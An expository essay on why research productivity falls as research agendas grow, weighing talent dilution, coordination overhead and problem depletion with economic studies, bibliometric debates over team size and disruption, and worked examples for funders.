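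In the model, each person has a general ability that makes a college degree worthwhile, an ability in research and an ability in other graduate jobs. People decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other jobs. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the distribution of these abilities in the population stays the same, so the average ability of researchers can change only because different people become researchers. Their estimate leaves out any improvement in schools or research training.

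One way to test whether the marginal researcher is weaker than the average one is to compare the earnings of people who switch sectors with those of people who stay. Someone who moves between research and another graduate job was probably close to indifferent between them, so switchers can represent people on the margin. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left for other graduate work earned 5.2% less than those who stayed, after adjustment for gender, race and ethnicity. Graduates who moved from other work into research earned 13.4% more than those who stayed in other work. In a second survey, which covers science and engineering jobs more broadly, people who left earned about 15% less than those who stayed, and people who moved in earned about 22% more than those who stayed in other work.

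This is evidence of positive selection into research, though bad luck could explain part of the pattern. If a poor year both lowers researchers' pay and prompts them to leave, those who leave will look less able than they are.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Their November 2024 draft, with data ending in 2017, gave a fall of 49%, and their January 2025 slides gave 48%. The 2026 version, which is on the American Economic Review's *Forthcoming Articles* list, also includes λ in the idea production function, which the draft had implicitly set to 1 by leaving it out. The main finding, that average ability roughly halved, did not change with the longer period or the addition of λ.

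They also say that the decline in research productivity, once adjusted for ability, is half of what earlier work had found. In the 2024 draft, the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017 while productivity growth stayed roughly constant, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of about six. If average ability halved, research labour adjusted for ability rose only threefold, and growth per unit of ability fell by a factor of three. Dilution of ability therefore explains a factor of two. Depletion, duplication, coordination costs or something else has to explain the remaining factor of three, so even on these estimates dilution is the smaller part.

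### Why college expansion matters most

Between 1960 and 2017, the share of the American labour force with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%, while the share of graduates who worked as researchers fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%. Multiplying the two gives researchers' share of the labour force, which rose from 0.6% to 1.4% because the growth in graduates outweighed the fall in the share who became researchers.

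These two changes push the average ability of researchers in opposite directions. As colleges admit people from further down the range of general ability, both the average graduate and the average researcher become less able. But if a smaller share of graduates goes into research and selection into research is positive, those who do are better suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu find that the second effect is small and that almost all of the decline comes from college expansion.

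The size of the decline depends on how widely general ability varies. If its standard deviation were 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, as in the worked example, expanding college from the top 10.5% to the top 37% would lower graduates' average ability by 29%. Ekerdt and Wu find a drop of about half because they estimate a standard deviation more than twice as large.

They infer this wide spread from the growing inequality of earnings among researchers and other graduates. When an occupation recruits from further down the ability range, the gap between its best-paid and worst-paid members widens. In the 2024 draft, they acknowledge attributing the whole increase in inequality to this effect. If graduates' earnings also became more unequal for other reasons, such as new technology that raised top salaries most, the true fall in ability is smaller than they estimate. They reply that other influences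 could equally have reduced inequality, in which case the true fall is larger.

Ekerdt and Wu check their model against an earlier estimate by the economists Carneiro and Lee, who found that college graduates' wage advantage would have been around 30% higher if graduates' average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32%. This supports their estimate of how much college expansion lowered the ability of graduates in general, but the estimated effect on researchers still depends on the model.

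Earnings also became more unequal among researchers aged 35 or under, by a similar amount. This suggests that pay isn't unequal mainly because older researchers are still earning from past successes that younger ones struggle to match.

The expansion of college also brought in more women, immigrants and people from ethnic minorities, and barriers may have kept able people from these groups out of research earlier. In their main model, Ekerdt and Wu assume that average ability is the same in every group and that differences in who becomes a researcher reflect barriers or preferences. If they instead attribute all of these differences to ability, they still estimate a fall of 53.1% when they divide people by gender and race. When they divide people by birthplace, for which the data start in 1970, the fall is 31.7%, compared with 37.6% in their main model for the same years. They consider it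 implausible to attribute all the differences to ability, because that would put the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among people born in the United States.

Employment followed the same pattern in other rich countries. Across 18 of them, researchers' share of the population doubled between 1980 and 2010, while their share of college graduates fell by about a fifth. Ekerdt and Wu have not estimated the change in ability outside the United States.

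### Test scores, patents and the Danish expansion

Test scores provide evidence that doesn't depend on earnings. Two American surveys followed young people from 1979 and from 1997, and both recorded scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the military uses to screen recruits. Ekerdt and Wu found that people who became scientists and engineers had lower and more widely spread scores in the later group. We would expect both changes if these occupations had begun to recruit people with lower scores. Scores among other workers did not change in this way, so a general decline in test results can't explain the difference.

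Ekerdt and Wu used patents to measure inventors' output. They grouped American inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted the citations their patents received in the ten years after the grant. To limit the effect of experience, they included only patents from the first ten years of an inventor's career. They compared inventors whose patents were granted in the same year and area of technology, and adjusted for the number of co-inventors.

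| Decade of first patent | Citations compared with inventors who started in the 1980s |
| --- | --- |
| 1990s | 13% fewer |
| 2000s | 29% fewer |
| 2010s | 42% fewer |

Comparing patents from the same year controls for any depletion that affects all inventors equally. Counts of breakthrough patents decline similarly, but with the fullest set of controls, the gap between inventors who started in the 1980s and those who started in the 1990s is too small to distinguish from chance.

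Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors might be less experienced rather than less able, because nobody can fully separate the effects of an inventor's cohort, experience and the year. Average experience is similar in each group, at about two years. But if later inventors have more to learn before they can contribute, as some economists argue, two years of experience may count for less than it used to. Survival could also produce part of the gap. An inventor who started in 1988 and is still patenting in 1994 has outlasted many others in the same cohort, while the cohort that started in 1994 has not yet had time to lose anyone.

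Evidence from the Danish PhD expansion is stronger and more direct than the American evidence on whether expansion lowers ability, because a government decision caused the expansion and the military had tested the men before they became researchers. It is weaker on how much lower ability matters for research. Entrants' average IQ fell by about six percentile points over the decade, but the resulting loss of output could be small or large, depending on how steeply research output rises with IQ.

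Akcigit, Pearce and Prato also conclude that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict if the people they attract are weaker than existing researchers. Education subsidies can make research subsidies more effective.

### Why adjusting for wages may not help

Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers by dividing research spending by male graduates' average income, so they adjust for differences in ability only through pay. Ekerdt and Wu point out in their 2024 draft that this corrects for a decline in researchers' ability only if the average graduate's ability stays the same.

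Suppose that in 1960 there are 100 researchers of ability 1 and that employers pay $100,000 per unit of ability. Research spending is $10 million and the average graduate also earns $100,000, so dividing spending by the graduate wage gives 100 effective researchers. Later there are 400 researchers of ability 0.5, and the average graduate's ability has also halved. Employers still pay $100,000 per unit of ability, so researchers and the average graduate now each earn $50,000. Research spending is $20 million, and dividing it by $50,000 gives 400 effective researchers. But 400 researchers of ability 0.5 supply only 200 units of research labour.

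Bloom and colleagues estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of graduates. If ability falls among researchers and other graduates alike, both spending and income fall with it, so the method counts researchers without adjusting for ability. A correct adjustment would divide by the pay of someone whose ability stayed constant, but identifying that person requires already knowing how ability changed. The problem is serious if Ekerdt and Wu are right that college expansion lowered the ability of both groups. Their own count of researchers, which ignores ability, has grown in much the same way as Bloom and colleagues' effective number.

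### A decline that stops but does not reverse

Ekerdt and Wu call dilution transitional because researchers' average ability stops falling once their share of the labour force levels off, although the decline has gone on for about 60 years. Average ability then stays at its new, lower level. Only the growth of research output recovers, because new researchers are then as able as existing ones.

Separating dilution from permanent causes therefore changes forecasts of long-run growth. In their slides, Ekerdt and Wu consider an economy in which productivity grows by 1.5% a year and the population by 1%. If researchers' ability is assumed to have stayed constant, they estimate a φ of −0.72 and forecast long-run growth of 0.58% a year. Allowing for the estimated fall in ability raises the estimate of φ to 0.07 and the growth forecast to 1.08%.

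If φ is −0.72, doubling the stock of results cuts the output of the same research labour by 39%. If φ is 0.07, it raises output by 5%. The second value implies that the American economy as a whole is not running out of ideas in absolute terms, although each proportional gain still takes more work than the last. Ekerdt and Wu, like Bloom and colleagues, set λ to 1 here, so φ still doesn't measure depletion alone.

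A single research agenda can likewise keep the average ability of its researchers steady as it grows, but only if the number of able candidates grows as fast. American colleges produced many more graduates, but in Ekerdt and Wu's model this did not increase the number of people of high ability. Similarly, a training programme that qualifies more candidates does not add able ones unless it also improves their ability or attracts able people who would otherwise have done something else.

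### Does the average matter if the best results count most?

Some people argue that average ability shouldn't be the concern, because science depends on its best results. If one discovery is worth more than a thousand ordinary papers, a funder should want as many chances of making it as possible, and weaker entrants still add chances.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. Suppose each researcher makes the same number of attempts a year, and the value of each attempt is the researcher's ability times luck. Suppose luck follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, so a result twice as valuable is a quarter as likely. The expected value of the best result is then roughly proportional to the square root of the sum of the researchers' squared abilities. When the agenda in the first table grows from the top 0.1% of candidates to the top 1%, that sum rises about fivefold. The best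 result is then expected to be about 2.2 times as valuable, although average ability has fallen by 29%, and there is about an 80% chance that it will come from one of the newcomers.

Clancy's *Science is getting harder* looks at how scientists rate Nobel-winning discoveries. Physicists tend to rate those of the 1910s to 1930s highest. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated higher than those from the first, but ratings showed no clear trend within the second half, even though the number of scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. With more scientists, one would expect the best discoveries to improve. Weaker entrants can't explain why they didn't, since adding weaker researchers doesn't by itself make a group's best work worse. Either good discoveries became harder to make or the newcomers somehow got in the way of the strongest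 researchers.

Newcomers could get in the way by taking up the original researchers' time. In the first section's example, a funder doubles the number of researchers on an agenda by adding ten newcomers who are 0.4 times as able as the original ten. The following table compares the enlarged group with the original ten working alone, for different amounts of time the original ten spend supervising and reviewing.

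| Time the original ten spend on newcomers | Total output | Expected best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +40% | +8% |
| 10% | +30% | +3% |
| 20% | +20% | −2% |
| 40% | 0% | −13% |

If supervision takes one day a week, the agenda produces 20% more in total but its best result is slightly worse, so the expansion suits a funder who counts papers but not one who cares about breakthroughs. The best result gets worse once supervision takes more than 16% of the original researchers' time. That threshold depends on how heavy the tail is. With an exponent of 3 instead of 2, extreme successes are rarer and the threshold falls to about 6%. With an exponent of 1.5, it rises to 25%.

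Supervision can also make newcomers better. If the original ten researchers each spend one day a week supervising, and this raises the newcomers' ability from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected best result is 20% better and total output is 60% higher than the ten would have achieved alone.

Heavy tails also make it more valuable to find the strongest researchers. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a nationally representative survey to estimate how productive researchers believe they are, based on what they would pay for the inputs they need. The estimated distribution was very skewed. They calculate that allocating the current budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars, and that better ways of identifying talented scientists would bring substantial gains. These figures rest on researchers' beliefs about themselves, which may be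 wrong. But if the skew is real, a funder may gain more by giving strong researchers better support than by adding places for weaker ones.

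## How much do larger teams lose to coordination?

Even if newcomers were as able as the people already on a team, output per person could fall as the team grew, because members would spend more of the week keeping one another informed. Fred Brooks showed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Training newcomers also takes up their colleagues' time.

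Suppose everyone on a team of n people works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours coordinating with each colleague. Each person has n − 1 colleagues, which leaves 41 − n useful hours, so the whole team has n(41 − n).

| People | Pairs | Useful hours per person | Useful hours for the team | Change if one more person joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 36 | 180 | +30 |
| 10 | 45 | 31 | 310 | +20 |
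| 20 | 190 | 21 | 420 | 0 |
| 30 | 435 | 11 | 330 | −20 |
| 40 | 780 | 1 | 40 | −40 |

If each person has 40 hours and spends one coordinating with each teammate, someone who joins a team of ten adds 30 useful hours but takes an hour from each of the other ten, so the team gains only 20. The team's useful hours peak at 420 with 20 or 21 people. A team of 40 has 40 useful hours, the same as one person working alone.

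In this example, the exponent λ of the idea production function is about 0.86 for a team of five, 0.68 for a team of ten and 0.05 for a team of twenty, and beyond that it is negative. A single value of λ therefore can't describe a team that grows a lot. The peak also depends on the price of a link. If each pair needed only six minutes a week, as might be possible for teams of AI agents, useful hours would keep rising until the team had about 200 members. (Steps that have to be done in sequence limit a project's speed separately, however little its members need to talk.)

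### How the work is organised

The same 40 people have far more useful hours if they split into four groups of ten and only the group leaders talk across groups. This cuts the number of pairs who coordinate from 780 to 186. Each group has 310 useful hours, for a total of 1,240, and coordination among the six pairs of leaders takes 12 of those. That leaves 1,228 useful hours instead of 40.

In a review of research on science teams, the US National Academies ask when a funder with $1.5 million left should support one team of 15 scientists and when it should support three teams of five. By the arithmetic above, the single team has 390 useful hours a week and the three small teams have 534 in total, after subtracting the time their leaders spend talking to one another. But this assumes that the leaders can pass on everything the other teams need to know. If the project is one experiment whose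 parts all have to fit together, the three teams will need many more links, and most of the advantage disappears.

Coordination also works differently in a team, an agenda and a field. Members of a team talk directly and share tasks. Teams on the same agenda mostly meet at workshops, review each other's papers and try not to repeat each other's work. Their approaches may also differ so much that they hardly help each other, which is roughly what the alignment researcher Nate Soares means when he says that alignment researchers don't "stack". Across a field, most people know each other only through publications, but they compete for the same staff and equipment. Erdil and colleagues point out that doubling a large research budget may not buy twice as much research, because the extra spending drives up prices.

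Evidence about the effects of size on research teams may not apply to whole institutions, or the reverse. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 papers, 42 of which reached a single overall conclusion or none. Of the 12 among those 42 that studied research teams, three found increasing returns to size, three diminishing returns, three constant returns, and two returns that rose and then fell. Of the 13 that studied whole universities or institutes, nine found increasing returns and three diminishing returns. Large institutions may gain from sharing laboratories and support staff in a way that large teams within them do not.

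### Less talk, more repeated work

The arithmetic so far includes only the time lost to communication, so it implies that 40 people who never spoke to each other would do best, with 1,600 useful hours. In practice, some of them would unknowingly do the same work.

Suppose each of the four groups can take on five problems from a list of 20 open ones. If the leaders meet to divide the list, the groups cover all 20. If each group instead picks at random, they cover 20 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 13.7 different problems on average, and nearly a third of their effort, about 390 of the 1,240 hours, duplicates another group's work. The leaders' 12 hours of meetings therefore save far more time than they take. With 100 open problems, random choice wastes about 90 hours, and the meetings take more time than they save only when the list has more than about 770.

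Duplication gets worse as an agenda runs out of problems, because the same groups are choosing from a shorter list. It also gets worse if they all pick the few problems that look most promising instead of choosing at random. Communication can itself cause duplication when it leads everyone to the same idea, which psychologists call herding. Some repeated work is useful, because a second team that gets the same answer has checked the first.

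### Estimates of λ

Economists have estimated λ across firms, industries and countries. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled these estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of around 0.2. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the resources for research raises the flow of new results by only 15%, so output per unit falls by 43%. The next unit adds a fifth of what the average unit produces.

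That would be an enormous loss if coordination and duplication caused all of it, but an unmeasured fall in researchers' ability also lowers the estimate. In the first section's example, an agenda doubles its staff with newcomers who are 0.4 times as able as the existing staff. An economist who counted heads would estimate a λ of 0.49, even though nobody lost time to meetings or duplicated work.

Bad data also lower the estimate. If a measure of research effort varies for reasons unrelated to research, the link between effort and results will look weaker than it is. Sequeira and Neves found lower estimates in studies that measured research resources by a country's population, a very crude measure, and higher ones in studies that counted research labour. Estimates were also higher in studies that used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in research effort with an outside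 cause. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be a fair sample of all those economists have made.

Erdil and colleagues are more pessimistic about the data. They argue that a measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming that λ is 0, meaning that effort makes no difference. Often none of the measures they could use passed this test. Since researchers clearly contribute something, the measures are probably poor, and a λ of 0.2 may partly reflect the same problem.

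The choice of λ also changes estimates of depletion. When research effort and its results both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, where β is 1 − φ. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 and got a β above 3, which puts φ below −2. If λ is 0.2, the same data give a β between 0.6 and 0.7 and a φ between 0.3 and 0.4. Old results then make new ones a little easier to find, and returns fall because too many people are working at once, whereas a λ of 1 implies that each new result makes the next much harder to find.

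### Research groups in British biology

National figures reveal little about what happens inside a group. For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker asked biologists who led groups at British universities how many people were in their group, and counted the papers each leader had published over five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 members, including the leader, and 22 papers.

Larger groups published more papers in total but fewer per person. Doubling a group's size went with about 48% more papers (a scaling exponent of 0.57). Papers from larger groups appeared in only slightly more prestigious journals and got only slightly more citations, not enough to make up for the lower output per person.

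Larger research groups publish fewer papers per member, but Cook and colleagues don't think coordination overhead is the cause. They found that a straight line fits the data on group size and output as well as a curve does. A leader with no staff publishes about 10 papers in five years, and each additional member adds about 1.9, whatever the group's size. By this line, a group of four publishes about 16 papers, or 4.0 per member, and a group of sixteen about 39, or 2.4 per member. The average falls because the leader's larger contribution is spread over more people. If bigger groups were less efficient, the sixteenth member would add less than the fourth.

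Cook and colleagues counted members on a single day but papers over the previous five years, so their figures for group size are noisy, which makes the exponent look smaller. Fewer than one in seven of the 2,849 academics they contacted ended up in the sample. Cook and colleagues also can't rule out that leaders of large groups contribute less, perhaps because they spend their time on management, while the other members contribute more.

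For a funder, the marginal return matters more than why the average falls. A new leader adds about five times as many papers as a new member of an existing group. Cook and colleagues conclude that funding more leaders with small groups would produce more papers, unless post-docs and PhD students cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. They concede that hiring more leaders would probably dilute talent by lowering the leaders' average quality.

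In very large collaborations, however, citations per member hardly change with size. *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* (2019) compares official research collaborations of different sizes. The number of papers grows roughly as the 0.5 to 0.6 power of the number of co-authors, and citations per paper as the 0.4 to 0.5 power. The two effects multiply, so a collaboration twice as large gets about twice as many citations in total. If citations measured scientific value, these collaborations would lose nothing by being large.

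But papers with more authors may attract more citations for reasons other than quality. *What Is Wrong With the Current Evaluative Bibliometrics?* lists several. A promising idea may attract more people, big groups welcome authors with a good record, and readers may trust a paper more because many experts have signed it. It also takes roughly ten times as many co-authors to double a paper's citations.

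### Why comparing existing teams isn't enough

People and projects aren't assigned to teams at random. Suppose team size has no effect on output per person, but hard problems go to teams of ten and easy ones to teams of five. If each person solves one hard problem or two easy ones a year, the small teams will look twice as productive per head. A funder who splits the large teams in response will gain nothing, because the halves will still be working on hard problems.

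The bias can also run the other way if the best ideas attract the most people. In software, Brooks's own field, managers add people to projects that are already late, so large teams would be behind schedule more often than small ones even if the extra people had helped. Comparing the same person's work in different teams removes differences between people, but not differences between the projects they chose to do alone and those they chose to do with others.

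An experiment can avoid this. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1 to 32 people. Each team had an hour to find reports of damage in the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines and put them on a map. The workers could chat, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Mao and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1, based on how many of its reports were correct and how many of 49 known events it included.

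Larger teams made better maps, though the gain per person seemed to shrink. People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, even though their pay depended on both their own activity and the team's result. They also shifted to easier work, spending about half as much time classifying reports of damage and about 50% more time dismissing irrelevant tweets. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. Like coordination overhead, it lowers output per person.

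Part of the fall in output per person comes from using up the easy events within the hour, not from working in a team. There were only 49 events to find, and some were easier than others. Any team would probably find the easy ones first, so a large team would reach the hard ones sooner and look less productive per person.

To measure what working together added, Mao and colleagues compared each team with the pooled reports of an equal number of people who had worked alone. Small teams generally did worse than the pooled workers, but teams of 16 or more did much better, scoring 0.54 on average against 0.35. Pooling more solo workers added correct reports but also errors and repeats, and after about eight hours of combined work, each additional person made the pooled map worse. Members of a real team could see and correct each other's reports.

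Many workers in the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have been better, although the larger teams in fact did better. But the task was easy to divide, required no expertise and lasted an hour, so we can't learn much from it about a research team that works together for years. The comparison may also overstate the teams' advantage, since someone who hired 16 solo workers could pay one more person to merge their reports and remove the mistakes.

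### Do large teams do a different kind of work?

A large team could produce as many papers per person as a small one and still do less original work. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) examined this using more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019.

They used a *disruption index*, which is based on what later papers cite. If later papers cite a study but not the earlier work it drew on, the study seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it seems to have developed it further. The index is

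D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the study but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the study. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the study, 40 cite it along with its references and 100 cite only the references. Then D is (60 − 40) / 200, or 0.1.

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grow from one person to fifty, disruption falls by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also tended to build on older and less popular work. Nearly two thirds of the difference in disruption remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for their content.

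Among papers that acknowledged support from large government funding agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, or because small teams feel obliged to do what they promised. A funder that splits its money among smaller teams may therefore not get the originality that small teams show elsewhere.

Critics say the index depends too much on how many references a paper has. Suppose the study above had cited more earlier papers. Some of the 60 papers that cited it alone would now also cite one of its references, which might leave F at 45 and B at 55, and R might rise to 300. D would fall from 0.1 to −0.025, although the research itself is the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists have driven the index down over time. If so,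 longer lists could also account for part of the 36-fold decline in disruption that Naudé found in entrepreneurship research. Petersen and colleagues also found that the link between team size and disruption was very small and became positive from eight authors upwards.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that small teams remain more disruptive after adjusting for citations, year and the length of reference lists. They argue that counting citations for only five years hides this, because small teams' best work often takes a decade or more to be recognised.

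Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the dispute by running every reasonable version of the analysis. They narrowed 320 versions down to 60 that they considered equally defensible. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these, and the other two showed no significant effect. But on average, a paper by seven authors scored only about 5% of a standard deviation lower on disruptiveness than a paper by two, while the gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30%. They conclude that the effect of team size is probably too small to matter for science policy, and warn that it could come from the conditions in which small teams work, such as institutions that support risky research.

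Then in October 2026 Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* reversed the finding. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as solo authors', and disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the scores. By this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The new index was also better than the old one at identifying Nobel-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs.

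Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) answered within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper reporting a Bose-Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium atoms shortly after another group had made one from rubidium. The paper developed the rubidium result, and the old index gives it −0.55, but the new index gives it +0.61. This happens because a reference with few citations can hardly lower the new score. If 1,000 papers cite a study and only 300 have ever cited one of its references, at least 700 cite the study without that reference, so the score for that pair is at least +0.4. Most references have few citations, so a famous paper will get a high average almost regardless of what kind of work it reports. This may also be why the new index is so good at recognising Nobel-winning papers.

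Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references and found that team papers were more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% that most clearly developed earlier work. This doesn't show that team papers are less likely to be at the disruptive end. The comparison covered papers with 20, 30 and 40 references, and in Huang and Xie's data most of the fall in the old index happens at lower reference counts.

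The objections to each index seem sound, so it is still unclear whether larger teams produce more or less disruptive work. If the effect is as small as Leibel and Bornmann suggest, its direction matters little to a funder choosing between team sizes. None of these studies measures a team's output per hour worked, so a large team could score higher on disruption and still be a poor use of money.

### A century of teamwork in economics

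In *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026) tracked team size in nearly 500,000 economics publications and working papers since 1886. Before 1950, more than 95% of publications had a single author. Teams have grown ever since, and so has the team size most likely to produce a highly cited paper. That size was one author in the 1950s (though the advantage was not statistically significant), two from the 1960s to the 1980s, three in the 1990s and 2000s, and four or more in the 2010s.

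Over the whole period, a paper with three authors was 4.8 percentage points more likely than a solo paper to be among the most cited 10% of its year. The advantage was 3.8 points for papers with two authors and 3.5 points for those with four or more. By the 2010s, the advantage for papers with four or more authors had reached about 9 points.

These advantages are per paper, but a three-author paper uses three people's time. Suppose a solo paper has an 8% chance of being highly cited and a three-author paper has a 12.8% chance. Three economists who each write a solo paper can expect 0.24 highly cited papers in total, while one joint paper gives them 0.128. To match the solo total, they would have to finish about 1.9 joint papers in the time each would take to write one alone. Co-authors may well manage this by dividing up the work, but Chen and colleagues' estimates don't show whether they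 do.

Chen and colleagues also use the COVID-19 pandemic as a sudden change in how hard it was to work together. They excluded papers about the pandemic and compared team sizes on new working papers with the earlier trend. In 2021, the share of papers with four or more authors was 6.7 percentage points above trend, while the shares with two or three authors were below it. They suggest that some economists switched to working alone while others formed larger teams, but the share of solo papers did not change significantly.

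Researchers did not choose the pandemic, so it gives better evidence of what larger teams lose to coordination than an ordinary comparison of large and small teams. But it cancelled conferences and visits while getting everyone used to video calls, and it's unclear whether working together became harder or easier overall. Large teams may have grown because video calls made them easier to run, which would mean that the difficulty of coordinating had kept some teams smaller than their members wanted.

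## How can the causes be told apart?

The yearly record of how many people worked on an agenda and how much they produced is poor evidence about why returns have fallen, because headcount, cumulative effort and the share of newcomers all rise together in a growing agenda. Erdil and colleagues calculated the size of this problem in Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, where research input and productivity have a correlation of about 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between two variables divides the number of useful observations by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 19 here, so the 67 yearly observations are worth only about three for estimating depletion and crowding separately.

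To tell the causes apart, a funder needs a break in the headcount trend or a comparison between people who differ in only one respect. More years of data on steady headcount growth wouldn't help much.

### Freezing or cutting the headcount

A hypothetical research agenda has grown from 10 people to 40, while output per head has fallen from 1.00 result a year to 0.45. The table shows what would happen next if a single cause explained the whole fall.

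| Sole cause of the fall | Output per head after a three-year freeze at 40 | Output per head just after a cut to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem depletion | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Talent dilution | 0.45 | 0.45 if typical people leave, 0.63 if only newcomers leave |
| Coordination overhead | 0.45 | 0.67 |

(The depletion row assumes that 40 people use up about 10% of the remaining problems each year. In the dilution row, every newcomer is 0.27 times as able as the original ten. The coordination row uses a constant λ of 0.42.)

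Only depletion goes on during a freeze. A cut shrinks the coordination losses at once, but it merely slows depletion to half its pace.

A funding cut reverses dilution only if the weaker people leave, which depends on how the funder makes the cut. Ekerdt and Wu found that Americans who left research for other graduate work had earned less than those who stayed, so average ability may rise if a funder stops replacing people who leave. If the funder ends grants abruptly, the most able people may get other offers first, and average ability may fall.

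Chance makes these differences harder to see in practice than in the table. At 0.45 results per head, the 40 people produce 18 results a year. Over a three-year freeze they would produce 54 results without depletion and about 47 with it, but if results arrive at random, chance typically moves a count of 54 by about 7 in either direction. A cut to 20 people would show a clearer difference. Over three years, they would produce about 40 results if coordination overhead had caused the fall and 27 if dilution had (assuming the people who left were typical), while chance typically moves the lower count by about 5. However, the cut would reduce yearly output from 18 results to 13 at best.

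A headcount freeze can also hide the depletion of problems. Newcomers produce more as they gain experience, and a new tool may open up new problems during the freeze. It helps to compare the agenda with a similar one whose headcount was not frozen over the same years.

### Comparing people and groups

A funder can test for weaker entrants without changing the headcount by tracking the researchers who were there before the expansion. New colleagues can't lower the ability of people who joined earlier, so if the earlier researchers' output falls while their groups stay the same size, weaker entrants are not the reason.

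It could still fall because researchers change over their careers. In the biomedical articles studied in *Publish or Perish*, average citations per article rise and then fall with experience when all scientists are pooled, but fall steadily when each scientist is compared only with their own earlier work. Articles whose first author is at the start of a career get 19 more citations than those by the most experienced first authors, a gap of about 65% of the average. For last authors, who usually run the laboratory, the gap is 14 citations. The number of articles a scientist publishes peaks after 21 to 25 years. A funder who measures citations could therefore see veterans decline on an agenda with plenty of good problems left, while one who counts papers could miss that the problems are running out because the veterans are still publishing more.

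The remedy is to compare veterans on the expanded agenda with researchers at the same career stage on other agendas. If the veterans now produce 0.80 of their earlier output and the comparison group produces 0.95 of its own, only a factor of 0.84 (0.80/0.95) is specific to the agenda.

To measure dilution, a funder can compare newcomers with veterans working on similar problems in the same year, so that both face the same depleted pool. The two groups should also have equal experience, since almost anyone is slower in their first year. Comparing newcomers with veterans' own first years would be skewed because the problems were easier then, and today's newcomers can't be tested on those problems because the answers are published. A partial solution is to use newcomers who have already worked elsewhere. Someone ten years past their PhD who joined last year can be compared with a veteran who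 is also ten years past theirs, although the veteran still knows the agenda better.

The natural test for coordination overhead is to compare small and large groups working on the same agenda. In the baseline from *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources* (2010), members don't affect one another's work, so a group's strength is the sum of its members' individual strengths and the average per member doesn't depend on group size. If output per head falls as groups get larger, the cause must be how members interact, what they share (such as equipment or a leader), or which people and projects end up in large groups. The comparison also misses any loss that affects the whole agenda. If two small groups unknowingly solve the same problem, both look less productive, and comparing small groups with large ones won't show a funder why.

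### A worked decomposition

Suppose the funder now has figures from these comparisons, all invented here, for the agenda that grew from 10 people to 40. The original ten worked in small groups, and some of them still do, but most of the 40 now work in large ones.

| Cause | Evidence | Factor | Share of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem depletion | Veterans in small groups produce 0.80 of their earlier output | 0.80 | 28% |
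| Talent dilution | Entrants produce 0.75 as much as a veteran on similar problems | 0.8125 | 26% |
| Coordination overhead | Whatever remains | 0.69 | 46% |

The dilution factor is the average ability of the 40 people, which is (10 × 1 + 30 × 0.75) / 40 = 0.8125. Depletion and dilution together would have lowered output per head to 0.80 × 0.8125 = 0.65. Actual output per head is 0.45, so the remaining factor is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69.

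The shares are in logarithms because the causes multiply. In ordinary units, a cause's share depends on the order in which the causes are applied. If depletion comes first, it lowers output per head from 1.00 to 0.80, which is 36% of the total fall of 0.55. If it comes last, it lowers output per head from 0.56 to 0.45, which is only 20%. With logarithms, depletion's share is 28% in any order (ln 0.80 / ln 0.45 = −0.223 / −0.799).

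The funder can check these figures against the output of people in large groups. Veterans there should produce 0.80 × 0.69, or 0.55, and entrants 0.75 times that, or 0.42. If veterans in large groups actually produce 0.65, entrants must produce only about 0.38 to match the total. That is 0.59 of a veteran's output instead of 0.75, so large groups would be lowering entrants' output more than veterans', perhaps because nobody has time to supervise the entrants.

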